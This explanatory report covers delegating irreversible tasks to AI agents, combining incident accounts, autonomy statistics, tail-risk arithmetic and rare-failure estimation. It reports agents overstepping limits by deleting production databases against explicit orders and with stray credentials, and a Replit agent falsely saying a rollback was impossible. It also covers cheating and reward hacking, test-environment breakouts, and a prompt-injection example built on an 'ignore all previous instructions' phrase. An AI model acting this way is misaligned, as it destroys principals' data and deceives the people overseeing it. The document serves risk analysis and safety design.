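# Designing for partly controllable AI agents in irreversible, high-stakes delegation

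## What it means to delegate an irreversible task to a partly controllable agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or make payments without a person carrying out each action. A chatbot's answers, by contrast, take effect only when somebody acts on them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools for actions such as running code, messaging other agents or calling an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Each use of a tool is a "tool call".

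Delegation means giving an agent both a task and the authority to act on it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. In software, authority mostly takes the form of credentials, such as passwords or tokens, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. This authority can be much broader than the task requires. A principal who asks for a small repair may, through a badly chosen token, give the agent the power to erase all of the business's records.

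An action is irreversible when nobody can restore what it changed, or when doing so would take more money or effort than the principal would accept. An email to a customer is irreversible once it arrives. Deleting a database can be irreversible if no good copy exists elsewhere, even if a firm could in principle re-enter three months of bookings by hand, because that may be more work than the principal would accept. The residual loss is whatever loss remains after every recovery, refund and repair. A task is high-stakes when the residual loss from one failure would be large compared with what the principal gains each time the task goes well.

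The agents people use today are partly controllable, meaning that their principals can steer, restrict or stop them to some extent but cannot guarantee what they will do.

### Why control is only partial

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which software approves actions in the user's place. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

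The agent may be overeager, in that it pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning out-of-date parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning to detect.

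Honest mistakes are about how far an action reaches. An agent may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or a colleague's branch as its own. Another case from the log seems to fit, although Anthropic does not label it an honest mistake. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have been someone else's.

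An attacker can also plant instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page might include an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and download and run a script. The agent receives both the page and the user's request as text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

Finally, a model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every new model for it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several later cases, from July and August 2026, in which models broke out of test environments, including two OpenAI models that hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test. An agent that seeks the answer key when its developers wanted it to solve the problem at least resembles an agent with its own goal.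 TechTarget interprets the cases more mildly, saying that in several of them a model exploited an accidental opening, such as a stray internet connection, with no malicious aim.

Better instructions can only partly prevent these failures. A principal can forbid the excesses they anticipate, but an overeager agent may find another. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy can break a rule about shared databases without recognizing that it has. In a prompt injection, someone else also gives the agent instructions, and a model with a goal of its own may disregard the principal's instructions altogether. Anthropic's approach is to block the dangerous action whatever its cause, which requires a mechanism outside the agent.

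### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, used it for about nine days to build an app for that community. During what Lemkin called a code freeze, the agent was to change nothing without permission. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collects posts in which Lemkin said he had given the agent that order eleven times in capital letters.

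The agent had far more authority than the order implied. By SaaStr's account, it had direct access to the production database, which held live business data, because Replit then used a single database for development and production. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one.

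After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

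The records were recovered, but SaaStr writes that the agent's false report nearly prevented this. This is perhaps the most worrying detail, because the user was relying on the agent that had caused the damage for advice on how to repair it. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing changes that included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Lemkin remained unconvinced about freezes. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce one in such apps, and that the agent had violated the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

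### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes what happened next. The agent hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

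Two of the causes Anthropic identifies seem to have combined here. The agent used a stray credential to delete something in its way, which matches Anthropic's description of overeager behaviour almost exactly. It also treated a production volume as a staging one, which is a mistake about how far its actions reached. The project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands without an explicit request, but it ran one anyway.

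Crane and Railway agree that a token Crane had created to add and remove web domains could delete production data, but they disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no restrictions by operation, environment or resource, so each one could do everything. Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that narrower tokens did exist, including some that cover only a single project. Crane's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice of access obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

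The accounts also differ on the backups, mostly because they were written at different times. Crane's dates from about thirty hours after the deletion, when the situation looked dire. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so they had apparently been deleted with it. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old, and the company restored from that. On Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

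Crane did not know that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery, and that it took thirty minutes once the two men were in contact. Many retellings stop at Crane's first post and wrongly describe a permanent three-month gap in PocketOS's records. The lasting losses were the weekend's disruption at the rental counters and the hours of emergency work.

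By the earlier definition, neither deletion turned out to be fully irreversible, though the people involved had good reason to think it was. The same command on the same database would have been final if Railway had kept no off-site copy. Whether an action can be undone depends heavily on the systems around it, which the agent and its principal may both understand poorly.

Both founders also published confessions that the agents wrote when questioned, which the press eagerly quoted. These confessions are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what went on inside the model. The Replit agent answered just as readily about the rollback, and its answer was wrong.

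Such reports have continued. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a since-deleted Reddit post from September 2026 in which a developer alleged that Claude Code had erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The best public figures on how often agents are in a position to cause a disaster come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The study used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

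These numbers are less reliable than they look. When the researchers checked Claude's work, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for involvement as upper bounds. All of the data comes from one provider, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations. The researchers also couldn't link calls from the same job, so a deletion that was dangerous only because of an earlier step might look harmless.

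Even taken at face value, 0.8% amounts to many actions, roughly 8,000 in the sample alone. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and match the average, they take about 80 irreversible actions daily, or some 29,000 a year. If one in ten thousand of those goes badly wrong, the company can expect about three serious failures a year. Real companies will not match the average, because agents do different work. An agent that edits code under version control may do almost nothing irreversible, while nearly everything an agent does when answering customers' emails is irreversible.

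The published percentages don't show whether a person was involved in every irreversible action. If the 73% rate of human involvement also applied to irreversible actions, more than 2,000 of the 8,000 would have gone ahead with nobody involved. Harder work gives some reason for particular concern, because Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

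People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Among Claude Code users, newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be corrected afterwards, but it offers much less protection against irreversible actions. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds, so no one watching would have had time to stop it.

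The amount of delegated work is growing. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic later reported, in an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If the share of tool calls that are irreversible stays at 0.8%, the number of irreversible calls will grow in proportion to the total.

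### The design questions

Anyone who delegates under these conditions has four decisions to make. The first is what to delegate at all, and the PocketOS case shows that this decision cannot rest on how routine the task sounds. The second is what to make recoverable. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, which the agent used, allowed none. (Railway has since given the API the same delay.) The third is how to contain the agent by limiting the credentials, systems and sums of money it can reach, regardless of its instructions. The fourth is which actions a person or software must review before they take effect.

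The remaining question is how and when to stop an agent. Lemkin could order a freeze but could not enforce it. He also had warning signs, because the agent had been inventing data and test results before it deleted anything. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) treat such earlier incidents as signs that more may follow and as reasons to reconsider whether the agent should keep working alone.

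## Why a high average success rate does not bound the worst loss

All of these decisions depend on how much an agent could lose. People usually quote the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, which is a poor guide to the possible loss. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time may be a safe choice or a reckless one, depending on how often it acts, how much harm its failures do, whether the principal could survive the worst of them, and whether several can happen at once.

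### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent fails on each action with probability p, independently of its other actions. The chance that it completes n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a success rate of 99.9%, p is 0.001, and over 1,000 actions the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Raising the success rate to 99.99% cuts that to about 9.5%. This is a big improvement, but if the agent then takes 10,000 actions the chance is back at 63%. When p is small, the answer depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of failures. A principal who wants less than a 1% chance of any failure over 1,000 actions needs an agent that fails about once in 100,000. (Showing that an agent is that good takes a very large number of tests, which is a difficulty of its own.)

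The agents at the company described earlier make about 29,000 irreversible tool calls a year. If one call in ten thousand goes badly wrong, the company has only about a 5% chance of getting through the year without a serious failure, even though 99.99% of calls don't cause one.

### What a failure costs

A success rate counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database as one failure each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

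A success rate can also miss a problem completely, because an agent can break a rule and still finish its task. In another of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller is the real customer, so no harm follows, but an impostor could have changed the booking the same way.

Most failures are probably mild. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. About 79% were harmless or involved a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, a language model classified them, and people may be more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it gives no failure rate. Still, the reports show many small losses and a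 few very large ones, and an average is a poor guide to the worst loss when losses follow that pattern.

Finance has standard measures for losses of this kind. The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. The value at risk at the 99% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. The conditional value at risk at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The table applies all three to a single task by two invented agents with the same success rate.

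| | Loss | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $0 | 98% | 98% |
| Minor failure | $50 | 2% | 1.9% |
| Catastrophe | $1,000,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Expected loss** | | $1 | $1,000.95 |
| **99% value at risk** | | $50 | $50 |
| **99% conditional value at risk** | | $50 | $100,045 |

Agent B's expected loss is 0.019 × $50 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000.95, about a thousand times agent A's. Its worst 1% of cases consists of all the catastrophes (0.1% of cases) and some of the minor failures (0.9%), so its conditional value at risk is (0.001 × $1,000,000 + 0.009 × $50) ÷ 0.01 = $100,045.

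The value at risk is the same for both agents because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. It would still be $50 if agent B's catastrophe cost a billion dollars. Conditional value at risk includes the catastrophe but averages it with minor failures, so it comes to $100,045, only about a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. At the 99.9% level it would be the full $1,000,000. A principal who uses this measure therefore has to choose a level strict enough to isolate the failure they are worried about. Expected loss doesn't distinguish agent B from an agent that loses $1,000.95 on every task. The principal would catch that agent on its first day, whereas agent B might work for months before anyone noticed a problem.

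Value at risk also depends on the period it covers. Agent B's value at risk is $50 for one task, but over 1,000 independent tasks it has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, and its 99% value at risk is about $4 million. None of these measures bounds the worst loss, because they cover only losses that someone has already listed and assigned a probability. Bounding the worst loss requires a limit on what the agent can reach or spend.

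### Losses that end the activity

Using expected loss assumes that later gains can offset a large loss, but there are no later gains if the loss ends the activity.

If a business stakes everything it has on a bet each round, with a 98% chance of growing by 5% and a 2% chance of losing everything, its expected gain per round is 2.9% (0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029). After 240 rounds, its expected value is about 950 times its starting value, but the chance that it still exists is 0.98^240, or about 0.8%. If many businesses took this bet, more than 99 in 100 would end up with nothing, and the average would be high only because the few survivors had grown more than 120,000-fold.

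An owner with one business and one run of rounds can't collect that average. A vendor whose agents serve ten thousand customers could truthfully report excellent average results even if a handful of those customers lost everything, and the winners' gains don't go to the losers unless somebody has arranged insurance.

Making the catastrophe rarer delays ruin. If the chance of losing everything fell to 0.2% a round, about 62% of the businesses would survive 240 rounds, though the share would keep shrinking towards zero after that. Limiting the size of the loss helps much more. If the bad outcome still had a 2% chance but cost 20% of the business instead of all of it, a typical business would grow by about 4.4% a round, because it could recover from each setback.

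Few mistakes by agents end a company, and both PocketOS and Lemkin got their data back. But what counts as ruin depends on who bears the loss. A deletion that would only cost a large firm some money could close a small one, and a research group that loses the only copy of its data has lost its project, even if the university is unaffected.

### Failures with a shared cause

The repetition formula assumes that failures are independent, which is often unrealistic for AI agents. Copies of an agent run the same model, usually with similar instructions. If a renamed database or a malicious web page fools one copy, it will probably fool many of the others.

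Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. Suppose instead that every failure comes from one shared fault, which appears on one day in a thousand and makes every action that day fail. Each action still has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the expected number of failures per day is still one. But the chance of any failure on a given day is now only 0.1%, and on a day when the fault appears, all 1,000 actions fail.

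Anyone who applied the formula to this company would greatly overestimate how often failures occur and underestimate how bad the worst day could be. The company would have about a 69% chance of seeing no failures in its first year, and might well conclude that its agents were perfect. Shared causes can also make incidents cluster in time, or lead a whole fleet of agents to make the same bad purchase.

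Agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they had seen, 34% of agents cheated. The repetition formula uses a single p for every action, but here the probability of cheating was 22 times higher for agents with a cheating neighbour. A destructive command might not spread as easily as a shortcut on a test. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue more generally that developers who focus on individual models underestimate the risks that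 arise when agents interact.

### What reliability tests have found

To measure what a success rate leaves out, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton University studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. They identified four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
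|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence is informative | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Whether it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; harm severity |

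A well-calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, using the squared gap between confidence and result.

To score outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, q, and compute (2q − 1)². A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and its principal can find the other 40% and stop delegating them. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time has the same average accuracy but scores 0.04, and its principal has no subset of tasks that is safe to delegate.

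The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general assistant work such as searching the web and handling files. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

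Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever a model's settings allowed. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination did not improve much on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse, which is a problem for anyone relying on an agent to flag the tasks it is about to get wrong.

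Improving a model's accuracy does not necessarily make it reliable, because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would be reliable, since it would be trivially consistent.

The safety results are more encouraging. A language model checked the records of each run for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes or skipped identity checks. The most recent leading models broke rules noticeably less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. In the airline tasks, the most common problem for every model was a wrong charge or refund. But a test of this size can easily miss a rare catastrophe. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. A model that did something disastrous once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance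 of doing it during the test.

The team left safety out of its overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average score. The team recommends treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, much as aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures of about one per billion flight hours.

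This is the right decision, but the separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It equals one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The worst harm counts only four times as much as the mildest. If every failure in the loss table above were a violation, with the $50 losses rated low and the catastrophe rated high, agent A would score 0.995 and agent B 0.994, despite a thousandfold difference in expected loss. A principal using such a score for a real decision should replace the weights with estimates of the loss from each failure.

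Stronger models released since that study are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

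These figures don't apply directly to everyday work. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the models answered questions without taking actions. But the repetition formula predicts the drop from one try to many, and the drop appears here in models with almost perfect single-try scores.

Single-try scores can also miss misconduct. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, also lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's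 Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan counts overstepping a boundary as cheating, and some of the cases closely resemble the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

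Even a 0.8% cheating rate is high for a task that can go irreversibly wrong. At that rate, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. The figure is also an average over scenarios, so it can hide a much higher rate in one of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a principal whose work resembled that scenario would face the 20% rate. Cheating can also inflate the success rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited models' work on a security benchmark and found that a large share of the recorded successes came from cheating.

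### The comparison with people

People also make rare, severe errors. Administrators delete the wrong database and clerks pay the wrong account, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from agents alone. This is a good objection to much of the writing about agent disasters, which rarely includes a comparison with how a person would have done.

People are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of research on marking exams. In one study it covers, 28 graders with a shared marking guide barely agreed with each other, and were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people on everyday reasoning questions they had answered wrongly, and found only moderate consistency between their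 first and second answers. So an agent's inconsistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a person. But these studies don't measure rare, severe errors, and it is hard to find good figures on how often people make them in the kind of work agents now do.

A fair comparison would give the person and the agent the same tasks, authority and safeguards, and would record the size of every loss as well as the number of failures. It would also hold the amount of work constant. Suppose a person makes a serious error once in 1,000 actions and an agent once in 10,000. If the person takes 50 actions a day and the agent takes 1,000, the agent makes a serious error every ten days and the person every twenty, although the agent is ten times more reliable per action. Whether this counts against the agent depends on if the extra actions were necessary. If they were, the alternative is twenty people, who would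 together make about one serious error a day.

The twenty people would probably make different mistakes at different times, though bad training can give them a common blind spot. The agent's mistakes are more likely to share a cause, so the comparison should include the worst day as well as the average one. If the agent turns out better than a person, that is a reason to prefer it, but not to drop the safeguards. Many businesses require a second signature on a large payment even from employees they trust.

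The other part of the objection is that doing nothing can also have irreversible results. If an intruder is using a stolen account to copy a company's customer records at three in the morning, an agent with the authority to shut down the account may prevent a leak that would be irreversible by the time an engineer woke up. The principal has to compare the losses from letting the agent act, waking a person, and waiting.

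Suppose waiting until morning costs $20,000 per incident on average. Letting the agent act immediately costs nothing 99% of the time, but 1% of the time the agent shuts down the wrong system, which costs $1,000,000. The expected loss from letting it act is $10,000, half the cost of waiting, and a company with large reserves should probably accept that risk. If a single $1,000,000 loss would bankrupt the company, it has good reason to wait or to look for a reversible version of the action, such as suspending the account instead of deleting it.

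## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The calculations so far have taken the failure rate as given, but in practice a principal has to estimate it. The simplest way is to run the agent many times and count its failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, and Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". For example, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks and one that fails once in 10 million would probably both pass 1,000 tests.

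### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent passes all of n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

By this rule, 1,000 clean tests show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The 130 runs per model in the airline tests described earlier could at best have shown a rate below 2.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If the agent fails once during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same rate takes about 470,000 trials.

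These numbers quickly become impractical. The company with 29,000 irreversible actions a year would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2.9 million to keep its yearly chance of a serious failure to 1%. Showing that would take 8.7 million trials without a serious failure, equal to 300 years of the company's irreversible actions.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure, including failures in tasks the agent finishes. Running one task 1,000 times gives little evidence about other tasks.

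### The limits engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

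They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale as engineers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. Some agents are a little like this, since they might make one high-stakes decision a day. But each trial of an agent means running a model through a whole task, often with other software attached, and then checking what it did. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

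In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, someone with no prior knowledge of it should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less expected them before the test.

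A good track record is a weak basis for that belief. Under similar assumptions, if a developer's last four products all met the standard, the next one has a 5/6 chance of meeting it. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the fix is another long run without failures. The same presumably applies when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, which now happens every few months.

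In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But once a test is long enough, the main doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that judges the results is correct.

### Forecasting from near misses

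A pass-or-fail test loses information because it counts an agent that nearly failed the same as one that was never close. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can see those probabilities can recover some of the lost information by measuring how likely a failure was, even when it didn't happen.

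Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour and converted it into a risk score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, they then estimated the survival function S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ.

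Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as the worst flood in a century, gives reason to expect that log S is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten points and extend it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert ψ back into a probability.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, a tester scores 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The line through those points is log S = −8.0ψ − 22.4.

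| How rare the query is | Risk score ψ | Chance that it causes a failure | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. The forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with about a 2% chance of causing a failure.

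Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all of the scores.

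But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a miss of this size made little absolute difference. Still, a principal with only one forecast can't tell whether it is accurate.

In most of these tests, a failure meant one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. Real failures can take many forms. When the researchers counted any answer containing a key ingredient as a failure, they had to sample each query 100 to 500 times. The forecasts stayed accurate but took much more compute.

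### Making failures common on purpose

The same query can also lead to a safe output on one run and a harmful one on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

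Sampling 10,000 times is slow, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make the model fail often by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the altered model and correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

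Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 samples, and each failure is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

On five open models, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests for which it found no failures, so the comparison gives little evidence about much rarer failures. The method needs access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the AI judge that labels each answer carry over into its estimates.

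A more basic danger is that the altered model may fail differently from the original. Suppose an agent can destroy a database by deleting its tables or by deleting the storage volume that holds it. If the altered agent nearly always deletes the tables, a few hundred samples may include no volume deletions, and the estimate will miss that failure even if the original agent is more prone to it.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain why longer outputs make this harder. An output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences between the two models compound. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, and one such sample can outweigh all the others.

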